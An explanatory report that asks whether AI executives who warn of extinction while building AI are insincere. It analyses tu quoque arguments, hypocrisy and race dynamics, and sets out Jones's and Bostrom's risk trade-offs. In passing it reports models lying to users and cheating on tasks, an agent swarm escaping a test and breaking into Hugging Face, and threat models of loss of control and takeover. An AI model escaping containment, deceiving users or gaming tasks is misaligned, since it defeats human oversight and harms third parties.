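# The charge that AI executives who warn of extinction while building AI are insincere

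## What is the charge, and what have the executives said and done?

The heads of several leading artificial intelligence companies have publicly warned that advanced AI could end humanity or do damage on a comparable scale, yet they have continued to build it in open competition with one another. Many people find this hard to reconcile. They reason that someone who really expected a machine to kill everyone would not race to make one, so the warning must be a pose or a sales pitch. The accusation goes back at least to 2023. It became prominent again in September 2026, when rival chief executives called within hours of one another for AI development to slow down.

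The four companies that matter most are all frontier companies, meaning they train the most capable AI models themselves. Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) recounts that Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research, with Altman as his boss, before he left and co-founded Anthropic. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Elon Musk's company xAI makes the Grok chatbot.

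### Why anyone thinks AI could kill everyone

People who fear the worst from AI usually have misuse or loss of control in mind. In misuse, a person kills others using skills that AI provides. *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (ABC11, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives the standard example of a criminal who uses AI to create and spread a disease that kills most of the world's population. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

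People could lose control of AI without anyone intending harm. Programmers do not write an AI model's behaviour line by line. An automated training process sets hundreds of billions of numbers, and nobody can yet confidently predict from those numbers what the model would do in a situation unlike its training, or set its goals by hand. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) start from this problem in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, and want a worldwide halt. They point out that today's models already lie to users and cheat on tasks despite their developers' best efforts, and are getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks. Many AI labs say they want to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. If such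 a system had goals that left out human survival, and people could no longer stop it, it might kill them to keep them from building a rival, or they might die as a side effect of whatever else it was doing. Altman (2015), in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, compared the side-effect case to handwashing, which people do without any ill will towards the bacteria.

Scher and colleagues think humanity would probably survive AI-assisted terrorism, or the wars and economic upheaval that AI might bring. They see losing control of AI as the main extinction risk. Part of the urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, so its capabilities could grow faster than anyone can check them. ABC11 reports that "No one knows" whether such fears are reasonable, and experts have reached no consensus on the odds.

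### What the executives have said

In his 2015 post, written before OpenAI existed, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He meant literal extinction. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone, whereas machine intelligence could. He wrote that surviving its development "may not be possible", but he gave no probability and guessed that the danger was still somewhat far away. The same year, in a remark his critics still repeat, he said that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that in the meantime there would be "great companies", as quoted in Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* (2026).

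On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. The Center deliberately left out odds, dates, mechanisms and policies. Dan Hendrycks, its director, told Roose that a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. Musk does not appear among the signatories of the *Statement on AI Risk*, although two of xAI's co-founders do. That March he had signed a more demanding letter, which called for a six-month pause in training the largest models and drew few signatures from the leading labs.

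The percentages come from interviews and need more careful reading. People in the field use "p(doom)" as slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. When an interviewer asked Amodei for his in September 2025, he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Scher and colleagues quote an earlier range of his, 10 to 25%, for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Neither figure is an estimate of extinction risk, since a pandemic that killed one person in ten would fit both descriptions.

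Musk has given the same range for two different outcomes. At an investment conference in Riyadh in October 2024, he put the chance that AI "goes bad" at 10 to 20%, a phrase that could cover many outcomes. The following spring, Senator Ted Cruz asked him about the annihilation of humanity, and he answered "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", within five to ten years. The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us* reports both remarks. The difference tends to get lost when the figures are repeated. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives Musk's 20% and Amodei's 25% directly after the 10 to 20% that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of the field, gives for human extinction, and a reader could easily take all of them for estimates of the same event.

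The statements of September 2026 are different again because they are calls for action. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. Since about the summer, AI had begun to speed up AI research drastically, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is far short of extinction, though he expected the scale of the damage to grow from there. He proposed pacing, which meant slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work could keep up.

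Altman agreed the same day. Musk did too, saying "Dario is right", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, called it a rare moment of public agreement among fierce competitors. Altman followed with a longer statement, which Kanchwala (2026) summarised in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He called losing control of the future to AI "unacceptable" and also warned that one person or company might use a very powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. He too said that pacing did not mean stopping.

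So the executives have warned of at least three things, and a critic who accuses an executive of not believing his own warning should say which one. Extinction means that nobody is left, while a civilisation-scale catastrophe can leave billions alive. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop the systems they have built, which may or may not kill them. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who joined the company's board in September 2026, distinguished loss of control from mass death. Without much better alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, he expected humanity to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence, and he wrote that "most people could die" if that happened.

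The speakers have also shifted over time, in different directions. After his bleak post of 2015, Altman described the bad case in an interview as "lights-out for all of us". He later became more optimistic. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) looked forward to "widespread flourishing", though he added that the outcome "is not guaranteed". The same month, after an attack on Altman's home, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, complained that some of the public talk about AI was "not necessarily responsible". By 30 November Altman's tone had hardened again, and he wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Landymore (2026) reported this statement with some mockery in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

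Amodei has changed his position on policy more than his estimate of the risk. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported him warning of a "real danger" of civilisation-level damage in January 2026, but he did not publicly support a slowdown until September. He still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling strong ones. He now sounds calmer about the size of the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the November sequel, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and argued that the right choices could make the risks "very small". This is compatible with his 25% estimate if that figure reflected the choices he expected people to make, though he did not describe it that way at the time.

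In July 2025, just after xAI released its Grok 4 model, Musk said that AI would most likely turn out well. He said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would not, since he would at least like to be alive to see it (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*).

### What they have done meanwhile

Each of these men runs a company that trains frontier models and keeps releasing new ones. OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026 (*Scaling AI for everyone*). In November it took $11 billion more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to a source cited by Reuters (*OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, 2026). Also in November, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial share sale in history, passing the $75 billion raised in June by Musk's SpaceX, now the parent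 of xAI (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Google funds Hassabis's work. The releases continued alongside the warnings. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra at about the time its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was calling for measures to keep humans in control (Outlook Business, *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control*, 2026).

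The companies have also slowed some of their work. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would slow the development of Astra over cybersecurity concerns, and it paused training in September after a model broke out of its test environment. Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, that when a model advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help improve its successors. Amodei conceded that this was well short of the 60 days he had previously called for.

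### Three charges in one

From these facts critics draw at least three conclusions, often without separating them.

The bluntest charge is that the executives do not believe what they say, which is different from saying they are wrong. The headline of Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses ‘Risk of Extinction’* (2023), published when the extinction statement came out, added that the CEOs "Are Trying to Find the Guy Who Did This". The joke refers to a television comedy sketch in which a man dressed as a hot dog helps a crowd look for whoever crashed a hot-dog-shaped car. Taken literally, it accuses the executives of dodging responsibility, which they could do while believing every word. The critics interviewed in the article went further. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, called the statement a "media stunt" that made the technology look far more powerful than it was and drew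 attention away from harms already under way. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, saw it as misdirection that suited the companies' business model. In September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning and a senior colleague publicly backed him, many people likewise explained it as fear marketing ahead of a share sale. But a motive to say something does not show that the speaker thinks it false, and even the hostile Gizmodo article treats the warnings as partly a sales tactic and partly an earnest prediction.

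Other critics believe the warnings are sincere and judge the executives more harshly for it, because on this view the executives know the danger is real and build the technology anyway. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, compared the industry to a driver doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. "You need to stop the car!" he wrote. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, decided he should have written 85 instead of 50. Evidence that the warnings are sincere does not answer this moral charge, which calls for a justification of building the technology at all. OpenAI's leaders recognised this in 2023, when they asked in *Governance of superintelligence* why they were building it "given the risks and difficulties", and began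 their answer with the much better world they expected it to bring. Amodei also cites the benefits, along with the fear that authoritarian states would build it first, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

The remaining conclusion is that the risk must be small. The reasoning is that the executives know the technology better than almost anyone and would die with the rest of us, yet they keep building it. Few people state this outright, and it is closer to an attitude than a thesis. The Gizmodo article describes it as one of two options open to a listener, who can dismiss Altman as unserious and assume that nothing needs doing.

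Nobody can consistently make all three charges against the same person over the same warning. If Altman does not believe that AI might kill everyone, he is not knowingly gambling with everyone's life, though he may be guilty of frightening people for money. The inference that the risk is small depends on the insincerity charge, because an executive's private belief that the danger is large is poor evidence that it is small. But insincerity would not establish that the risk is small, since a cynical warning can still turn out to be right. The rest of the report tests the three charges in turn.

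## What can an argument from a speaker's conduct prove?

All three charges start from the observation that the executives say one thing and do another. Logicians have long studied this kind of argument, often using the example of a parent who smokes. The Canadian philosopher Douglas Walton gives a version in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (2010). A parent tells her child not to smoke because it is unhealthy, and the child rejects her argument because she smokes herself.

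A parent who smokes but tells her child not to has not contradicted herself, because "smoking is unhealthy" and "I smoke" can both be true. Philosophers call the clash between her advice and her behaviour a pragmatic inconsistency. Answering someone by pointing to such a clash is a tu quoque, Latin for "you too". The clash gives the child no good reason to smoke, because the parent's behaviour doesn't change the damage cigarettes do or weaken her medical reasons for avoiding them. But the child has learned that either the parent doesn't believe what she says, or she believes it and something else keeps her smoking.

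Walton treats the child's reply as a circumstantial ad hominem, an argument that discounts what someone says because of their interests, position or conduct. In his account, a speaker argues for some conclusion, but her actions show that she is personally committed to the opposite. That casts doubt on whether she sincerely believes her own argument, so the argument loses some or all of its plausibility. Walton thinks this reasoning is not always a fallacy and holds provisionally, until someone raises a question that the critic cannot answer. He lists four such questions. Do the words and the actions really clash? Can the speaker explain the clash? Does her argument depend on her credibility? Is the critic concluding only that her credibility is open to doubt, or that what she said is false?

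The parent can easily explain why she still smokes. She can say that she has tried hard to quit and that nicotine is addictive, which is one more reason for the child not to start.

It can be harder than it looks to tell whether a speaker's words and conduct clash. Walton discusses an old example in which a critic calls a hunter barbarous for killing animals for sport, and the hunter asks why the critic eats harmless cattle. But the critic objected to killing for amusement, and the logician Augustus De Morgan pointed out in 1847 that a true parallel would need a person who "turns butcher for amusement".

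The case against the AI executives has a similar weakness. Someone can build AI and consistently believe that it might kill everyone. At most, building it commits them to thinking that the risk is worth taking or that they are permitted to take it. Their conduct directly contradicts their words only if they have also said that nobody should build such systems. Musk comes closest, since he signed the 2023 pause letter and now runs a company that trains frontier models. Altman and Amodei have asked for slower development rather than a halt.

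### Five conclusions a critic might draw

Someone who says "you claim X, but you don't act on it" could be arguing that X is false, that the argument for X is bad, that you don't believe X, that your word is weaker evidence for X, or that you have no right to lecture other people about X. Each of these conclusions needs a different extra premise, and some of those premises are much easier to support than others.

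Textbooks condemn the inference from a speaker's conduct to the falsehood of what the speaker claims. Trudy Govier (1981), in *Worries About Tu Quoque as a Fallacy*, writes it as a three-line argument: A advocates a principle, A does not follow it, therefore it is false. She calls this a "blatant fallacy of relevance", though she doubts that many people argue so crudely. A critic can repair the argument by adding the premise that the speaker knows whether the claim is true and would behave differently if it were. If a lung specialist who plainly wanted to live, and who could stop whenever he liked, smoked twenty cigarettes a day, one might begin to doubt the case against cigarettes. But his smoking is evidence about the danger only because the example rules out addiction and recklessness.

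Advice is a little different from a claim of fact. In *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, the American philosopher Scott Aikin (2008) points out that when people with the means and the motive to follow their own advice regularly fail to, their failure is some evidence that the advice is impracticable. He then shows how easily this inference goes wrong, using the example of Al Gore, who campaigned against global warming and travelled by aeroplane. Aikin compares Gore to a passenger in a train robbery. If all the passengers rush the robber, they will overpower him, but if one does it alone, he will get shot. A passenger who says that everyone should rush the robber, but stays seated until the others move, is not a hypocrite.

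Aikin thinks that such a charge can rebound on the critic, a reversal he calls "tu quoque judo". If a man as motivated and well-off as Gore cannot avoid flying, that shows how little governments and industry have done to provide an alternative, which was Gore's complaint. The parent's failure to quit likewise supports her claim that cigarettes are addictive. An AI executive can similarly argue that if even a company that fears the technology cannot stop building it, the race must be as dangerous as he claims. This argument works only if the race is what keeps him building. Altman wrote his bleak post about machine intelligence before OpenAI existed, so he is more like someone who took up smoking after warning against it than a smoker who can't quit.

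It is also hard to infer a flaw in an argument from the speaker's conduct. If the premises are true and the conclusion follows, the argument is sound whoever makes it. Aikin argues that hypocrisy can still be "meta evidence" about an argument's quality, though he accepts that a tu quoque can be a way of changing the subject when one is losing. An insincere or incompetent speaker may well have cherry-picked the evidence or left out the standard objections, and a listener new to the subject may not be able to tell. So the critic must also show that the speaker is insincere or incompetent and that the listener cannot check the argument. Even then, the speaker's conduct is only a reason to look harder or ask someone else.

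The charge that the speaker does not believe X rests on the maxim that actions speak louder than words. Aikin qualifies this maxim at length. The speaker's circumstances must resemble those the advice is meant for. A father who sends his son to bed early and stays up late is not applying a double standard, because adults need less sleep. The conduct must also be a habit. A vegetarian who once gave in to a plate of ribs was weak, but she may be sincere. Finally, the words and the conduct must be close in time. Otherwise, every atheist who was once an altar boy would count as insincere.

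The executives' conduct clearly passes two of these tests. They build AI every day, and they do so in the same weeks in which they give the warnings, so neither a single lapse nor a change of mind can explain it. Their circumstances are more open to dispute, because each can say that the advice was for the whole industry and that he runs only one company in it.

Passing the tests would still not prove insincerity. Aikin writes that a person with a stable habit of ignoring her own advice is "truly insincere", which seems too strong. Plenty of people smoke every day for forty years while believing that it will probably kill them. He more or less concedes the point at the end of his paper, where he describes the smoking father as a man who holds that he shouldn't smoke and smokes anyway. To infer disbelief from conduct, the critic has to add the premise that nothing else explains the conduct.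 That means ruling out addiction for a smoker, and ambition, the hope of great benefits, and the belief that abstaining would change nothing for an AI executive.

The critic's argument is strongest when he concludes only that the speaker's word should carry less weight. Govier offers this as the more plausible reading of most real cases. If A advocates a principle but does not follow it, this suggests that A does not take it seriously, so others need not take A's advocacy seriously either. Whatever reason people have for following the principle, "it does not presently come from A". In one of her examples, Calgary city workers struck for seven weeks in 1978 and settled for a rise of about 8%, after the aldermen had told them that wages must stay low to control inflation. A year later the aldermen voted themselves a 48% rise. The workers were furious, and Govier thinks they had a point. The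 aldermen's rise did not show that inflation was harmless, but it made the case for restraint hard to accept from them.

Govier's conclusion removes a reason to believe a claim without supplying a reason to reject it. Suppose a listener had started to worry about AI only because Amodei had put the chance of things going very badly at 25%. If Amodei's conduct persuades the listener that the figure is worthless, he should go back to whatever he thought before he heard it, but he has no reason yet to feel safer than he did then. Woods, in *Lightening up on the Ad Hominem*, would add that the doubt should be provisional, since someone who makes such an argument is questioning the other party's good faith, and the other party may have an answer.

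### Standing to blame

The remaining complaint, that the speaker has no business lecturing anyone, is about a right, which philosophers call "standing to blame", and not about evidence. Yaure's *Why does possessing standing to blame matter* discusses three widely recognised conditions for having it: the matter must be the blamer's business, the blame must not be hypocritical, and the blamer must not be complicit in the wrong. In 2010 the philosopher R. Jay Wallace published the best-known account of why hypocrisy matters. According to *The Commitment Account of Hypocrisy*, he argues that a hypocritical blamer shields herself from the criticism she directs at others. Everyone has an interest in being spared such criticism, so she in effect treats her own interest as more important than theirs.

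In *The Walk and the Talk* (2019), Daniela Dover challenges the common belief that people ought not to criticise others for wrongs they have committed themselves. Brunero's *Hypocrisy and Conditional Requirements* retells her example of Harold, a governor who denounces men who hire prostitutes but regularly hires them himself. If hiring prostitutes is wrong, Harold should stop doing it, and he has no reason to stop criticising it. If it is not wrong, he should drop the criticism and may go on hiring them. In both cases, what he ought to do depends on whether the practice is wrong, not on the mismatch between his words and his conduct. Dover attributes what is objectionable about Harold to his insincerity.

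Brunero thinks she has refuted only a careless statement of the rule. If the rule were "if you do it, you must not criticise others for it", a member of a criminal gang would have a duty to keep quiet about the gang's crimes because he took part in them, which is absurd. Brunero's version forbids only the combination of doing a thing and criticising others for it, so one can comply by giving up either the conduct or the criticism.

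An executive could escape the hypocrisy charge completely by continuing to build AI and never mentioning the danger again, which should worry anyone who uses the charge against AI companies. If the building is reckless, he should have stopped building instead. Dover and Brunero would agree about that, and would disagree only about whether his hypocrisy had been a further fault.

A speaker's standing to blame others also matters less here than the anger in the debate suggests, because a warning need not blame anyone. A driver who has ignored a barrier can still warn others that the bridge is out. If an executive attacks a rival for racing to build AI, others can object that he is hypocritical and complicit because he is racing too. But if he says only that the technology may kill people, he is blaming nobody, so whether he has the right to say it is irrelevant.

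### One gibe, in numbered premises

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight. It called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or at least slow the development of new frontier models, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported. David Sacks, an investor and formerly the Trump administration's "AI czar", made the argument from conduct that month, jeering that the company warns of catastrophe and then races ahead anyway.

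As a piece of mockery it needs no further defence. As an argument that there is nothing to fear, it has to run something like this:

1. Anthropic warns that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe.
2. Anthropic races to build advanced AI anyway.
3. Nobody who believed such a warning would race ahead.
4. So Anthropic does not believe its warning.
5. If Anthropic does not believe its warning, the danger is not real.
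6. So the danger is not real.

Sacks supplied the first two lines of the argument. He did not supply the claim that no believer would race ahead, or the claim that Anthropic's disbelief would show there was no danger. The smoking parent is a counterexample to the general idea that people never do what they believe to be deadly. Anthropic's proposal creates another difficulty for the argument, because the company asked the leading laboratories to slow down together. Continuing while the others continue does not go against that advice, just as the train passenger does not go against his own by staying in his seat.

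Even if Anthropic were bluffing, line 5 would need a defence, because it requires the critic to treat the company's private opinion as a reliable guide to the danger while dismissing its public statements as worthless. That position can be coherent, since a tobacco company's internal memos could be excellent evidence about cigarettes even when its advertisements were not. But the critic would need evidence comparable to the memos, and racing ahead is a poor substitute, since a company might race for many reasons. The critic would also have to explain why so many people outside Anthropic, with no stake in its bluff, have the same fear.

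Sacks may never have meant to go as far as line 6. *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (Ma, 2026) reports that, in a post the day after Anthropic's announcement, he blamed AI chief executives for hyping the technology's enormous risks without explaining its benefits. In the same post, he warned that AI under government control could have "Orwellian" consequences, rewriting history and putting Americans under mass surveillance. He therefore does think AI is dangerous, but he fears a different danger from the one Anthropic describes.

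On other occasions he has alleged a motive. In an October 2025 post, he accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or its largest firms shape the rules to serve their own interests. He repeated the accusation in August 2026. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that burden the leading companies and spare smaller ones (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Such a motive would help explain why a company might issue a warning it did not believe, so it lends some support to line 4 but none to line 5.

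*萨克斯称Anthropic控制AI节奏呼吁实为RSI不在场证明* (历史的进城, 2026), a Chinese account of Sacks's remarks, reports that by the end of October he was describing Amodei's September call for pacing as an alibi. He argued that Anthropic is pushing towards self-improving AI as fast as anyone, and that if the technology ever runs out of control, the company will be able to say that it wanted to slow down and the others refused. He added that Anthropic must have known the whole world would never agree, which made the appeal mere virtue signalling. This is a better objection than the gibe. It directly challenges the train-robbery defence, because a passenger who calls for a rush that he knows nobody will join does little to help the other passengers.

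Sacks's alibi charge is also in tension with any claim that the danger is unreal, because people prepare alibis for things they think may happen. If he is right, Anthropic takes the possibility of runaway AI seriously and is going ahead anyway, and his complaint is the same moral one that critics like Häggström make.

### Say-so and reasons

The most useful of Walton's four questions for the AI debate is whether the speaker's argument depends on her credibility. If the parent says only "trust me, it's bad for you", the child has only her word to rely on, and her own smoking counts against it. If she shows the child evidence of what smoking does to the lungs, her habits hardly matter, because the child can examine it directly.

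Executives' warnings differ in how much they rely on the speaker's credibility. The 2023 statement on extinction carried weight because of who signed it, so the signatories' conduct is fair to bring up. The same is true of Amodei's 25% figure, because a listener can't tell from the number what evidence it rests on. By contrast, Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) describes at length the risks he expects from powerful AI. Readers can assess each of its claims without knowing who wrote it, and objecting that Amodei builds AI does not answer those claims.

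Some of the most important claims fall between these two kinds, because the speaker gives a reason that only insiders can properly check. Outsiders do not have to rely on Amodei's word about the break-in at Hugging Face, since it happened at another company and OpenAI has acknowledged its part in it. But his other reason for slowing down is the speed-up in AI research, and much of the evidence for that is held inside the companies. A sceptic may reasonably ask whether a firm preparing to sell shares has picked examples that suit its case. Aikin's point about cherry-picking applies most strongly here.

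Most people cannot assess even the published arguments and have to trust somebody, but that need not be the executives. The charge "you're building it too" is not true of Scher and colleagues, so anyone who wants to dismiss their warning has to find a fault in their reasons.

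## Can someone consistently build what they say might kill everyone?

A critic who concludes from an executive's conduct that he doesn't believe his own warning has to rule out several other explanations. The executive may think that others will build the technology whatever he does, and that it will be less dangerous if his company takes part. He may think that the danger is real and the benefits are worth it. He may be happy to stop if his rivals did, but see no point in stopping alone. Or he may believe the warning and fail to act on it, out of weakness or because he has persuaded himself that continuing is justified. More than one of these explanations may be true of the same person.

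Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, called speculation about other people's psychology "fraught" but considered what might motivate these executives. He ruled out ignorance of the danger, because Altman and Amodei have talked about it so much. He suggested four other motives: the thought that someone else will do it anyway, each company's belief that humanity needs that company to get there first, a macho confidence that "we can handle it", and commercial pressure. He thinks all four play a part and that none is an excuse. None of them requires anyone to be lying, though critics who see the warnings as marketing can fairly object that talking about a danger does not prove belief in it.

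People have knowingly taken such a risk before. Häggström recalls that some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and judged ignition very unlikely, but called further work "highly desirable". The project tested the bomb anyway, in July 1945. Few people would conclude from this that the worry was insincere. But the physicists thought the chance was tiny, whereas some AI executives have put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more.

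### One more company in the race

A company lowers the risk of catastrophe by building AI only if the risk would be higher had it stayed out, however high the risk is either way. A company that cut the risk from 90% to 89% would make everyone slightly safer, while one that raised it from 1% to 2% would double the danger.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the risk of extinction without the company, p, is 20%. If the company joins, the race speeds up, which adds 2 percentage points, but its safer practices spread to its rivals, which removes 5. The risk with the company, q, is then 17%, and the company has made the world safer. If speed instead adds 5 points and safer practices remove 2, q is 23%, and the company should never have existed. In either case, its chief executive could honestly tell an interviewer that he puts the risk at about one in five. A listener who hears only that figure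 cannot tell whether the company raises or lowers the risk, so neither "he admits it's 20% and he's still building" nor "at least he's honest about the risk" settles whether he should be building.

Amodei makes this comparison in his November essay, without the numbers. He says that Anthropic, run as he intends, could leave the total risk lower than if the company did not exist. A careful company is meant to lower the risk by pushing its rivals to adopt safer practices, which he calls the race to the top. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and he says those companies almost always take more interest in that practice afterwards. But he admits that being ahead also "accelerates the field". He doesn't estimate the size of either effect, and only the companies' record could show which is larger.

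Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, likes the recruiting trick but doubts the bargain. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, which is a poor trade if even the industry's best practice is far from good enough. He also notes Amodei's concession that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. So q depends on how a company takes part. It might be below p if the company stays just behind the leaders and above p if it takes the lead.

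In Häggström's history of the companies, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI's founders had similar ideals but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group presumably thought its own company would make things safer. If they had all been right, the risk would have fallen with each new company, and today's four-way race would be safer than if DeepMind had worked alone. That would be a surprising result of commercial competition, which Amodei himself says can drive a race to the bottom. Some of the founders were probably wrong, though all of them may have been sincere.

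An executive who would stop if his rivals did may consider both p and q appalling and believe that the risk would be far lower if everyone stopped together, but he cannot bring that about on his own. Häggström likens the companies to people who always cheat in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would do better if neither cheated than if both did. But someone who would cooperate if he could trust the others makes the same moves as a cheat while he can't.

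### What size of gain would justify the risk

Someone could also accept that building AI raises the risk of extinction and still favour building it for its possible benefits. The Stanford economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both tried to work out how much risk those benefits could justify. They treat this as a choice for humanity, not for one company.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a benevolent planner who must decide how long to run an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. Each year the AI runs, there is a 1% chance that it kills everyone, a figure Jones says he made up. Americans today consume about $40,000 each a year, and economists usually value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times as much. This multiple rises as people get richer, because extra money matters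 less to them and staying alive matters more. Jones shows that the planner should switch the AI off when the multiple reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is ten.

How soon that happens depends on how fast extra money loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, which economists call logarithmic utility, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the multiple reaches ten. That takes 40 years, over which the yearly risk adds up to a one in three chance of extinction, and the planner accepts it. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner should stop at a multiple of five. The multiple is already six, so he should never switch the AI on.

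Jones measures risk aversion with a coefficient, which is 1 in the logarithmic case. At 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit, however rich people become. With a coefficient of 2 and the 1% yearly risk, the planner runs the AI for four and a half years and then switches it off, accepting a 4% chance of extinction in exchange for a 57% rise in living standards.

In a second version, the whole risk comes at once when people adopt the AI, and the AI may also lengthen lives. Jones works out the largest chance of extinction that the planner should accept:

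| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite wealth at once | Infinite wealth, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Even infinite wealth would not persuade a cautious planner to run a 10% risk. Halving the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200 in Jones's model, matters far more to the planner, who is then weighing years of life against years of life. Amodei's 25% isn't a chance of extinction, but if it were, a planner with a coefficient of 2 should refuse those odds for wealth alone and accept them if AI also doubled people's lifespans. So someone who gives such a figure can consistently favour building AI if he expects large enough medical gains from it. Amodei wrote in September that AI could cure most major diseases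 in the next five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Jones's calculations also suggest that money is a poor reason for a very rich person to take this gamble, since the rich gain least from getting richer. He did not mean his figures as a verdict on AI, and he lists things they leave out. The planner in his model cannot spend money on safety or wait until AI is less dangerous. The model also counts a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, and Jones accepts that people who think extinction is worse than that might want lower limits. The effect of giving more weight to future generations depends on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because there is an endless future to lose. If it also lengthens lives, the acceptable risk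 can exceed 90%, because all those generations would live longer too.

Bostrom, long known for warning about human extinction, compares AI development in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too. He estimates that the average person has 40 years left, and that this would rise to about 1,400 years if superintelligence permanently gave everybody the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone, a launch lengthens the average life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40.

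Bostrom then gives people the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. On the simplest version of his formula, if the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a fifth of what remains every year, people alive today should wait a little over three years and launch when the risk is about 10%. After that, waiting another year would lose more lives to ordinary causes than it saved. Waits of many decades make sense only when the risk starts very high and safety work progresses slowly. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly, then pause for some months or a few years before full deployment, when researchers have the real system to study. This would not justify racing all the way to deployment. One of his preferred pauses is for the leading company to use its lead to take precautions, although he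 thinks that any lead today is only a few months. He adds that his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own.

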